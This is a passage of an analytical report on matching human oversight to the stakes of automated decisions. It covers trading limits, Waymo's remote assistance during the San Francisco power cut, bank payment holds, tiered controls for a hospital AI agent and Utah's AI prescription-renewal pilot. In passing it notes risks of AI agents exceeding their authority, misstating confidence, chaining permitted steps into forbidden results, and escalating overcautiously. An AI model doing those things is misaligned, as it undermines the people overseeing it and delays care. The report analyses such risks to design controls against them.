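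The paper is right about approval and mostly right about live supervision. At Knight's loss rate, even a well-trained team that responded in two minutes would have lost $20 million. But under the paper's alternative, people still have to choose the limits, connect them to the software that sends orders, and review them when markets change. People at Knight and Citigroup had months or years to do this work and didn't. Knight never linked its $2 million limit to its orders, and Citigroup went nine years without applying its New York limit in London.

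People can oversee fast trading by setting limits, but this oversight can be illusory too if nobody maintains the limits. Limits are easier to test than a trader's attention. A firm can send a fake $444 billion order through a copy of its systems and see whether anything blocks it, but it can't easily know in advance whether a tired trader will read the 19th warning. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them.

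Live supervision still has some value when losses build up slowly enough for a person to step in. The Citigroup trader took almost 14 minutes, but cancelled $24.6 billion of orders that no automatic control had suspended.

The proposal to pass only ambiguous cases to people is less convincing. Both disasters would have been unambiguous to a system with the right information, but the faulty parts lacked it. Knight's order software didn't detect that the orders were complete, and Citigroup's price field was wrong. A system that estimated its own uncertainty from the same bad data would probably not have referred either case to a person. An independent limit on total exposure doesn't depend on identifying the cause of the error.

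### Financial regulators and AI agents

Regulators have so far mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, covered them in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), agents were a new focus, and the risks FINRA lists include agents that exceed their user's authority and decisions that are hard to trace. FINRA's report also describes ways to monitor generative AI more broadly, such as logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check for errors.

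FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* also lists agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" as a risk. The warning is sensible for an agent that rebalances a customer's savings. But high-speed trading was too fast for people to approve each order long before AI agents, so the warning makes sense there only as a demand that people approve the agent and its limits. This difference may soon matter, because InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some firms are exploring agents that generate trading strategies and execute orders with varying levels of human oversight.

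In Europe, ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading in February, which touched on AI because firms increasingly use it. RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider how AI influences their algorithms in their mandatory annual self-assessment, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. The existing rules already make a firm fully responsible for trading software it buys from someone else, which would presumably include an agent built on another company's model.

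In the UK, the FCA and the Bank of England's PRA fined Citigroup under rules that require trading systems to prevent erroneous orders. Those rules apply to any kind of software, so a bank whose AI agent entered a $444 billion basket could expect similar treatment.

If AI agents revise their own trading strategies, the requirement that a person authorise every substantial update may become harder to meet. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* described this requirement as a heavy burden in 2021, because trading algorithms change constantly and sometimes urgently, and suggested that software might replace some of the human approvers. If an agent made one substantial change an hour over an eight-hour day and each took two hours to review, the firm would need two full-time reviewers for that agent alone, and every improvement would arrive at least two hours late. It would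 be cheaper for a person to authorise a range within which the agent may adjust its strategy, and to review only changes that go beyond it.

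## Why do acceptable delay and cost differ between sectors?

A trading program can buy $10,000 of shares without human approval, while a repeat prescription worth a few dollars may wait two days for a doctor's signature. Five factors explain most of this difference, and each affects a different part of the break-even formula. High stakes don't explain it, since a fully automatic defibrillator shocks a dying patient without anyone's approval.

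### Five factors

The delay loss, D, depends on how fast harm grows while the system waits and on the pattern of that growth. In a cardiac arrest, harm builds every minute, whereas delaying a house payment does almost no harm until the hour the sale is due to complete, when it can do a great deal. An average delay loss is a poor guide when harm depends on a deadline.

A safe fallback, such as an insulin pump's background rate, keeps D small. Cardiac arrest has no safe fallback, because doing nothing is the worst option.

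If people can undo an action, they can reduce the loss from an error, L, afterwards, so an audit may replace prior approval. The chance to undo an action usually expires, whether it is a bank transfer or a prescription. For example, a bank may be able to recover transferred money only until the recipient moves it elsewhere.

The number of decisions and the value of each determine whether the staff cost, c, is affordable. A $4.50 review costs more than the typical London trading race is worth, but it is negligible compared with a $58 million order to sell shares.

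Who bears each loss also matters. A company that counts only its own losses will check too little if patients bear the losses from errors, as with the renewal service. It will check too much if it bears the losses from errors while its customers bear the delay.

### How a driverless car asks for help

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a car's software encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual obstruction, it sends a request to an available human agent with the right training. The agent answers the question or suggests a path, then takes the next request. This is closer to approval before action than to supervision, because nobody watches a particular car. However, agents see only the cases the car defers, and the software can reject their advice.

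*Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that about 70 human agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. A signal's median one-way travel time is 150 milliseconds to the American centres and 250 to those abroad, so most of the wait comes from finding an agent and from the agent's reading and thinking.

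Outsiders can only roughly estimate how busy these agents are. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo's 400,000 rides a week come to about 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, the team could handle about three and a half requests per ride in an average hour. One agent for 43 cars may therefore be ample on a normal day.

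The agents also make mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after an agent gave the car incorrect information. Every company had assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice.

But a car that never asked for help would not be a good answer to slow replies, because cars that go ahead wrongly are dangerous too. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

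### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

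Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a later filing to the state's utilities commission. Lights began failing around noon, and the company says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed, so some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic jams. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

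The total amount of work doesn't explain the backlog. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have finished the 58 hours of work in 50 minutes. So many requests must have arrived at once, or answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or only some of the agents were free and trained to respond.

The backlog may also have generated new requests for help. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that agents may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car separately. A blocked car may then send its own request. The simple queueing formula assumes that waiting cases don't generate new ones, so it would understate the delay here.

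*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. An ambulance encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who phoned the company to have the car moved was still on hold ten minutes later. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo therefore had a queue for people trying to get its cars moved as well as one for the cars themselves.

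The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because cars that were already out still had to get off the road. The agency admits it can't fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. Its records also differ from Waymo's. For instance, Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

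There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline during an emergency without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text message. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that in December the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the problem an "operational management failure".

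### When stopping isn't safe

Stopping is a sensible fallback for one self-driving car on a quiet street when its software has low confidence, because a wait of a few seconds only annoys a few drivers. It becomes dangerous when many cars stop together or one stops in front of an ambulance. The harm from waiting depends on what else is happening in the city, which the car may be unable to detect.

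Where the vehicle stops also matters. Aurora says its truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the agents. But according to the filing, cars waited at junctions for slow answers during the power cut, so a fallback needs to cover slow answers as well as lost connections.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason the lights are off and reduces their requests. Marking regions is probably a better remedy than hiring. If all 829 cars sent a request at once, 70 agents giving 30-second answers would need about six minutes to clear the queue. To answer every car immediately, Waymo would need another 759 agents. At $90 an hour each, they would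 cost about $68,000 an hour and have almost nothing to do on most days. Marking the region once replaces hundreds of separate confirmations, but it also means more crossings that nobody has confirmed.

At the city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also described a triage system for urgent problems and more training for hotline staff. It would not disclose the ratio of agents to cars or when it would increase capacity. These changes don't solve every kind of blockage. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026 a line of robotaxis sat behind a disabled one and held up traffic into the Presidio, a large park. Waymo blamed extreme congestion.

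In December, Waymo lost fares and the city bore most of the other costs of the delay. California has started to change that. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that DMV rules require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, reports that companies must also be able to clear cars from an emergency area within two minutes of being told to.

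A further law takes effect in July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the company must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, and local technicians it can send out immediately after a crash or when an official asks. The added capacity won't help if there are too few agents to answer. The bill's sponsor wanted to limit the number of vehicles per remote operator, but the official summary of the final law doesn't mention a limit.

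Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the same law penalizes companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. Half an hour is far too long for someone in cardiac arrest, so the two-minute rule probably gives patients more protection.

### Holding a suspicious payment

Bank payments have a much better fallback, because the money normally stays with the sender's bank during a delay and other people's payments aren't blocked. The hardest fraud to deal with involves a criminal tricking the customer into sending the money. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help, because the password and the device are genuine.

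Software can score every payment for signs of fraud and release most of them within seconds, but UK rules normally give banks until the end of the next business day to get the money to the recipient's account. An explanatory memorandum published by Better Regulation says that banks may take up to 72 hours more if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) says that the change came into force on 30 October 2024 and that a bank may use the extra time only if it needs it to question the customer or a third party.

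The bank must establish its grounds for holding a payment by the end of the next business day, and the hold must end by the fourth business day. A payment ordered on a Friday could therefore be held until the following Thursday. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* explains that the bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the bank needs from them. The bank can also refuse the payment, normally with notice and reasons, according to a policy note on the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's website.

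The hold gives the investigator time to obtain facts the software lacks, for example that the "builder" first contacted the customer by text message that morning. This should make the review more useful than a second look at the same data. The hold won't always work, because some criminals coach their victims to reassure the bank.

Whether the holds are worthwhile depends on how many frauds they stop and how many genuine payments they delay. Public figures on either are hard to find, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a bank sends a million payments a day, of which 100 are frauds worth £2,000 each. A 15-minute call about every payment would take 250,000 staff hours a day. Instead, software holds the 1,000 most suspicious payments, which include half of the frauds, and the calls take 250 hours. If staff persuade half of those 50 victims to stop, they save £50,000, while the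 calls cost £7,500 at £30 an hour.

The remaining £42,500 outweighs the delay to 950 genuine payments only if those customers lose less than about £45 each on average. Most people would probably lose less than that from a day's wait, but a family that misses the completion of a house purchase could lose thousands. A good policy would call customers whose payments have a deadline first.

The bank's incentives may not lead it to such a policy. If it has to refund victims, it gains from each fraud it stops, while its genuine customers bear most of the inconvenience of a hold, so it would tend to hold too many payments. The four-business-day limit protects those customers from an endless investigation, but doesn't restrict how many of them have payments held.

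### Six kinds of decision compared

The table splits emergency treatment into two rows, because a shock and a stroke procedure allow very different amounts of time.

| Action | Time available | Harm from lateness | Harm from error | Can people undo it? | Where the human stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast market order | Microseconds | A lost trade, often worth a few pounds | Tiny once, ruinous if repeated | Rarely, except by trading back at a loss | Sets limits beforehand and can stop the program |
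| Instant payment | Seconds, or days if suspicious | Usually small, large if there is a deadline | The sum sent | Only until the recipient moves the money | Investigates the few that software holds |
| Driverless car's request | Seconds | Small at first, severe if the car blocks an ambulance | A crash or an illegal manoeuvre | Not after a crash | Advises when the car asks |
| Emergency treatment: shock | Seconds | A lower chance of survival | An unneeded shock, usually with little effect | No | Presses the button, or only attaches the pads |
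| Emergency treatment: stroke | Minutes | More brain damage | A needless or missed procedure | No | Reads the scan and decides |
| Prescription renewal | Days, if tablets are left | None until they run out | Anything up to a hospital stay | Until the patient takes the tablets | Signs first, or audits later |
| Screening mammogram | Weeks | Worry, but little medical harm | A missed cancer or a needless recall | Partly, at the next screen | Reads the images before the result goes out |

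Whether an action should wait for human approval depends on the harm from delay as well as the harm from a mistake. A defibrillator may deliver a shock without approval, and a driverless car makes most of its decisions by itself, though both can kill. A prescription renewal can wait for a signature even when a mistake would lead only to an extra clinic visit, because the patient loses nothing while she still has tablets.

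The break-even formula shows why. Leave out false alarms, and suppose that waiting for the reviewer costs a fraction k of what an error would cost, so that D = kL. The break-even point is then

p* = c/(dL) + k/d

As the stakes rise, the first term shrinks towards zero, so the cost of staff stops being a reason to skip review. The second term doesn't change. If the wait costs 1% as much as an error and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds about 1.4%, whether L is a million dollars or a billion.

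High stakes therefore justify paying almost any price for a reviewer, but they don't justify a long wait when waiting endangers the same person an error would. They also don't justify review by someone who can't judge the case, such as a bystander using a defibrillator, because k/d grows without limit as d approaches zero.

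## How can oversight be matched to the stakes of an action?

One way to match oversight to the stakes is to sort an AI system's actions in advance and give each kind its own control, much as the MASAI trial reserved a second radiologist for the riskiest mammograms. A single system may take trivial and dangerous actions within the same minute. If people must approve every action, they spend most of their time on the trivial ones, but if they only audit, the dangerous ones take effect before anyone looks.

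### Sorting the actions

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI agent handles routine work on medicines and tests, and one pharmacist reviews it for ten hours a day. Before the agent starts, staff list everything it can do. For each kind of action, they ask how bad the harm would be if the action were wrong, until when somebody could undo it, how often the agent is unsure, and how long the action can wait before the delay does harm.

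| Action | Number an hour | Harm if wrong | Can staff undo it? | Agent unsure? | Time it can wait | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order concentrated potassium | Rare | Death | No | Any doubt is too much | Varies | Hard limit |
| Change the dose of a blood thinner | 8 | A major bleed or a clot | Only before the next dose | Often | About an hour | Approval |
| Switch an antibiotic from a drip to tablets | 12 | A slower recovery | Yes, at the next dose | Sometimes | Most of a day | Delay with a right of veto |
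| Repeat a routine blood test | 40 | A needless needle | Until someone draws the blood | Rarely | Hours | Sampled audit |

Concentrated potassium can stop the heart, so the software blocks the agent from ordering it and leaves that to doctors. The agent needs approval to change a blood thinner because a mistake could cause severe harm, there is time to ask, and a pharmacist can judge the dose from the patient's kidney results. Under a *delay with a right of veto*, the agent announces an antibiotic switch two hours ahead and makes it unless the pharmacist cancels it. If an action is dangerous and can't wait, staff can only restrict its range beforehand, as trading firms do by setting limits.

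The table gives default controls, but doubt about a particular patient should move that case to a stricter one. Language models frequently misstate their confidence, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government. It's therefore safer to base the move to a stricter control on facts that software can test, such as a missing kidney result or two records that disagree, than on the agent's confidence alone.

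Reid and colleagues also point out that an organisation loses control as its agents start dealing with other organisations' agents. This can make actions harder to undo. The hospital can cancel an order in its own software, but perhaps not after an outside pharmacy's agent has acted on it, so the same order may need approval when it is sent outside the hospital.

### Deadlines and fallbacks

The deadline for an answer depends on how long the fallback takes. The agent sends each blood-thinner request at least an hour before the next dose is due. If the pharmacist doesn't answer, the ward nurse holds the dose and phones the on-call doctor, which can take half an hour, so the pharmacist has 30 minutes to respond. Holding a dose briefly is usually safer than giving one that may be wrong, but holding it all night is not, so the fallback has to end with a particular doctor deciding.

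A veto works only if a reviewer is on duty to use it. If the pharmacist leaves at 8 p.m., a switch announced at 7 takes effect at 9 with nobody there to stop it. The software should therefore require approval for these switches whenever a reviewer won't be on duty for the whole window. The patient then stays on the drip until morning, which does little harm.

### Fitting the work to the reviewer

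Each of these choices may be reasonable, but one pharmacist has to do all the resulting work. Reid and colleagues warn that when many agents interact, oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. The hospital can check for this before the agent starts. The pharmacist can complete 20 reviews an hour, and the plan requires 20 in that time, 8 for dose changes and 12 for antibiotic switches, which means 100% utilisation and a backlog that keeps growing.

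The hospital could hire a second pharmacist at $90 an hour or review fewer switches. Suppose 8 of the 12 switches each hour meet simple criteria, such as no fever for a day and a patient who can swallow, and 2% of those 8 are still wrong, with each error costing $200. A pharmacist who catches 70% of errors would prevent about $22 of harm an hour by reviewing those 8, so the hospital moves them to audit. If each error cost $2,000, reviewing them would prevent about $224 of harm an hour, and the second pharmacist would be worth hiring.

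The hospital audits one in eight of the switches it no longer reviews and one in 40 of the blood tests, which adds two reviews an hour. It also adds one seeded error an hour, a fake dose change that the software has to block even if the pharmacist approves it. That brings the total to 15 reviews an hour, or 75% utilisation, and an answer takes 12 minutes on average. If dose changes go to the front of the queue, they take about seven minutes.

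Some hours will be busier than average, so the hospital also needs a capacity threshold, a queue length at which the rules change. If five dose changes are ahead of a new one, the six reviews take 18 minutes on average and have about a 7% chance of running past the 30-minute deadline. With nine ahead, the chance is nearly 50%. The hospital might therefore set the threshold at five, beyond which new dose changes go straight to the on-call doctor and the agent stops proposing antibiotic switches until the queue clears.

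### Changing the controls on evidence

After ten days the pharmacist has seen 100 seeded errors, enough to measure a catch rate of 70% to within about nine percentage points. After 25 days the hospital has audited 250 of the switches that nobody reviewed.

Staff should decide beforehand which results would change the controls, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. After a clean audit, the hospital might stop reviewing some of the remaining switches. If the pharmacist catches fewer than half of the seeded errors, the hospital should cut the number of reviews per hour. After one serious error, every switch should require approval again until someone finds the cause. It makes sense to relax controls slowly but tighten them at once, since undetected errors harm patients and the only cost of an unnecessary week of approvals is some extra staff pay.

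### Utah's three phases

Utah's pilot with Doctronic, the prescription renewal service from the earlier examples, changes the oversight of the same action as evidence builds up. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases. The last column assumes that the AI keeps passing 28% of requests to a doctor, as it did in the first five months.

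| Phase | Patients covered | When a doctor reviews a renewal | Cases a doctor sees per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before it goes to the pharmacy | 100 |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards, in every case | 100 |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, in a monthly sample of 5–10% | 32 to 35 |

Phase two removes the patient's wait but doesn't reduce the doctor's work. Its protection depends on how soon the review happens, but the state says only that it comes "soon after" the prescription. A deadline would be better. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires a review of every decision.

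In phase three, most of the doctor's remaining work is the 28 escalated cases, so reducing unnecessary escalations would save the doctor more time than shrinking the sample.

Sources also disagree on what the figure of 250 in phase one refers to. The signed agreement refers to patients, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Under the current rule, described on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, each group of medicines advances after 250 prescriptions in that group, if the office approves. The pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed the rule on a date the page does not give.

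The new rule is much stricter. The agreement lists at least nine drug classes, so if these are the groups, doctors would check at least 2,250 prescriptions, 250 per group, before every group had advanced. But a group can still include drugs with very different risks. The blood clot group includes both aspirin and apixaban, a stronger drug that can cause serious bleeding. If 200 of its 250 renewals were for aspirin, the group would advance with little evidence about apixaban.

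### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Doctors agreed with 69% of the escalations and called the remaining 31% overly cautious.

News accounts put the doctors' agreement with the recommended renewals at either 91% or 97%, and both figures come from the data sheet. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first doctor agreed with 91% and wanted more information about the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed that 9%. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) gives only the 97% figure.

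The 91% is the better measure of agreement, because nobody gave a second opinion on the cases the first doctor approved. If two doctors each objected to 9% of renewals at random, at least one would approve 99%, but both would approve only 83%. The 97% does imply that both doctors wanted more information in about 3% of the recommended renewals.

Out of 100 requests, the first doctor approved about 65 renewals that the AI had recommended. Both doctors needed more information before they would approve another two, and about nine patients had to see a doctor unnecessarily.

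These are not error rates, because a doctor's request for a recent blood test doesn't show that the renewal was wrong, and doctors who agreed with the AI judged only the information it collected. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent review.

In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials say that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but the agreement rate is a poor way to detect rare, dangerous mistakes. If competent doctors disagree about 9% of renewals, an AI's dangerous mistakes in 1% of them would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

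The Utah Department of Commerce holds another company, Legion Health, to a stricter standard. Legion Health runs a similar renewal pilot and must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. If the state counted agreement in the same way, Doctronic would miss the 98% threshold with a rate of either 91% or 97%. Doctronic's own agreement with the state lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no number.

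### The call to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Board signed the letter objecting to the pilot. They asked the state to suspend it immediately and complained that they had learned of it only after it went live. The heads of the state's licensing division and AI office refused the next day in the *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), because a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They invited the board to review the data with them.

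This was a reasonable answer about the patients in phase one, but critics worry mainly about what happens after that phase. The American College of Physicians objects to any AI that approves renewals without a doctor's review at the time, because a refill request may be when someone notices a worsening condition. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

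Both objections are strong for a drug like apixaban. They are much weaker for an antihistamine, where a missed problem would rarely do lasting harm and a doctor's time could go to sicker patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) took a similar view in a memo of 6 May, which proposed safeguards that vary with the drug:

- Doctronic should stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, altogether.
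- Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and any "yes" should go to a doctor. The first supply should last 30 days, with a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review every six months after that.
- The AI should never renew a short course of steroids by itself, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a doctor at day 60 and then every quarter.
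- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and see a doctor at day 90.

The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list and now has a joint working group with the board. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that no disagreement between the AI and a doctor had been rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk", though Doctronic provided those ratings. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit.

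Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. The agreement runs until late October 2026, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says continuing after that would need a decision.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose doctors had reviewed 250 renewals and found nothing wrong. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The highest error rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%. For n cases, setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

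| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors that could remain in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A clean phase one would therefore be good evidence that the AI is wrong less than one time in 20, but weak evidence that it is wrong less than one time in 100. That may be enough for an ordinary drug. In the earlier example with a $500 error, review was worth its cost only above an error rate of 2.3%, so 250 clean cases would justify dropping prior approval. With a $10,000 error, the break-even error rate was 0.11%, and even 1,000 clean cases would not justify dropping it.

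The actual results included some doubtful renewals. If both doctors had doubts about 8 of 250 renewals (about 3%) and all 8 were errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be just under 6%. Even a company that met Legion's targets could have up to 4 disagreements in the first 250 cases and 9 in the next 1,000, which would give upper bounds of about 3.6% and 1.6%.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch 70% of them, finding none in 250 cases puts the upper limit on the true error rate at about 1.7% instead of 1.2%. If they catch only 20%, the limit is 6%. A pilot ought to measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the cases before anyone relies on a result of no detected errors.

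The 250 cases may not be independent either. Doctronic says many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the AI doesn't know that a patient has developed kidney disease, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong, or none. In the worst case, 250 prescriptions for 100 patients are only as informative as 100 independent cases, for which the bound is 3%. The original wording, 250 patients, was better in this respect.

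Rare, severe harm is the hardest to rule out. If an AI seriously injures one patient in 10,000, there is an 88% chance that 1,250 reviews will include no such injury. Sampling in phase three would hardly help. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month and doctors read 10% of them, they would need 25 years to review 30,000. For this kind of harm, hard limits and reports from patients and pharmacists are more useful than a larger sample.

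Software updates weaken the evidence further, because reviews of the old version provide little information about the parts that changed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals when doctors find its escalations overcautious. That is a sensible improvement, but it moves cases the AI used to escalate into the group that doctors will eventually stop reviewing.

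Restarting prior review after every update would make improvement very slow. A company could instead run the new version on past cases and have doctors read only those where the recommendation changed. If an update changed 40 recommendations in 1,000 cases, reading those 40 would take two hours. This method can't test new questions to patients, because the old records don't contain answers to them, so an update to the interview would still need a new period of prior review.

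### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The same AI might therefore need closer supervision if it orders a drug than if it suggests one, or if it runs at night with nobody on the ward.

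The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The Act also requires the system's design to help them stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer must catch or how quickly they must answer. It also applies to a whole system, so a hospital whose agent counts as high-risk would still have to sort the agent's actions by their stakes. Auditing the agent's blood-test orders could well be enough, provided staff can also stop the agent.

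These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its main start date, but an amendment postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as prioritising emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

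### Actions in the wrong tier

The procedure depends on staff sorting the actions correctly. Flecainide, which can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, was on Doctronic's list even after several Utah clinicians had vetted the list and removed other drugs. It came off only after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised its inclusion.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memo may contain a similar mistake. It says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and gives this as a reason not to insist on access to patients' full records. But it then calls for laboratory tests before refills of several drugs on the list.

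Critics outside the project should check how actions are sorted before launch, as the medical board wanted. Any action that nobody has classified should need approval by default. Staff should also sort actions by drug and patient instead of by broad class, and move an action to a stricter tier after a near miss, without waiting for an injury.

### Small actions that add up

An action can be harmless once but dangerous when repeated. One blood test takes a few millilitres, but a sick patient who has several a day for weeks can become anaemic. Auditing each order separately would not reveal the problem, because each one looks fine. Repeated prescription renewals carry a similar risk, as the Utah Medical Board warned.

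Limits on totals solve most of this problem. The hospital can require approval for tests beyond a daily limit per patient. Utah limits the number of refills a patient can get before seeing a clinician.

A second cap should cover all patients together. If the agent normally proposes 12 antibiotic switches an hour and then proposes 40, the software should pause it, because a data fault is more likely than 28 extra patients recovering in that hour. An agent might also reach a forbidden result through a series of permitted steps, such as raising a dose by 10% five times. The limit on dose changes should therefore apply to the total change since a doctor last approved the dose, which is 61% in this example.

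### Pressure to relax the review

Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review, although the company calls the fee temporary. The three-minute review in the earlier examples costs $4.50, so at those rates Doctronic loses money on every renewal during phase one. Its founders expect the cost of an AI consultation to fall from a few dollars to pennies, which would make the doctor nearly the whole cost. That could make it easy for them to believe the doctor is no longer needed, even if they are sincere about safety.

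Liability can counter this pressure. When the state examined Doctronic's terms of service, they waived the company's liability for malpractice and capped most claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. If a $10,000 error costs the company only $200, its break-even point rises from 0.11% to about 5.6%, and it has a reason to drop reviews that patients would want. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It now says that companies in its programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or self-insure.

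The other remedy is to let someone who doesn't profit decide when to relax the review. In Utah, the state must approve the move to phase two. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again. To prevent this, a new drug or a major update should go back to phase one.

Some other Utah pilots have rules for tightening review as well as relaxing it. In those that let AI diagnose and treat a few simple conditions, two doctors must approve every prescription at first. The company can apply for lighter review only after at least 95% agreement and no missed hard limits across hundreds of cases. If there is a severe injury, everything returns to full human review. Doctronic's agreement would be better with the same rule.

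### Patients who wait longer or get less checking

If the AI uses the same confidence threshold for every patient, those it is less sure about wait longer. In Utah, the about nine unnecessary escalations per 100 requests may fall mostly on people with several illnesses. But patients from a group that was rare in the training data can get too little checking if the AI is confidently wrong about them.

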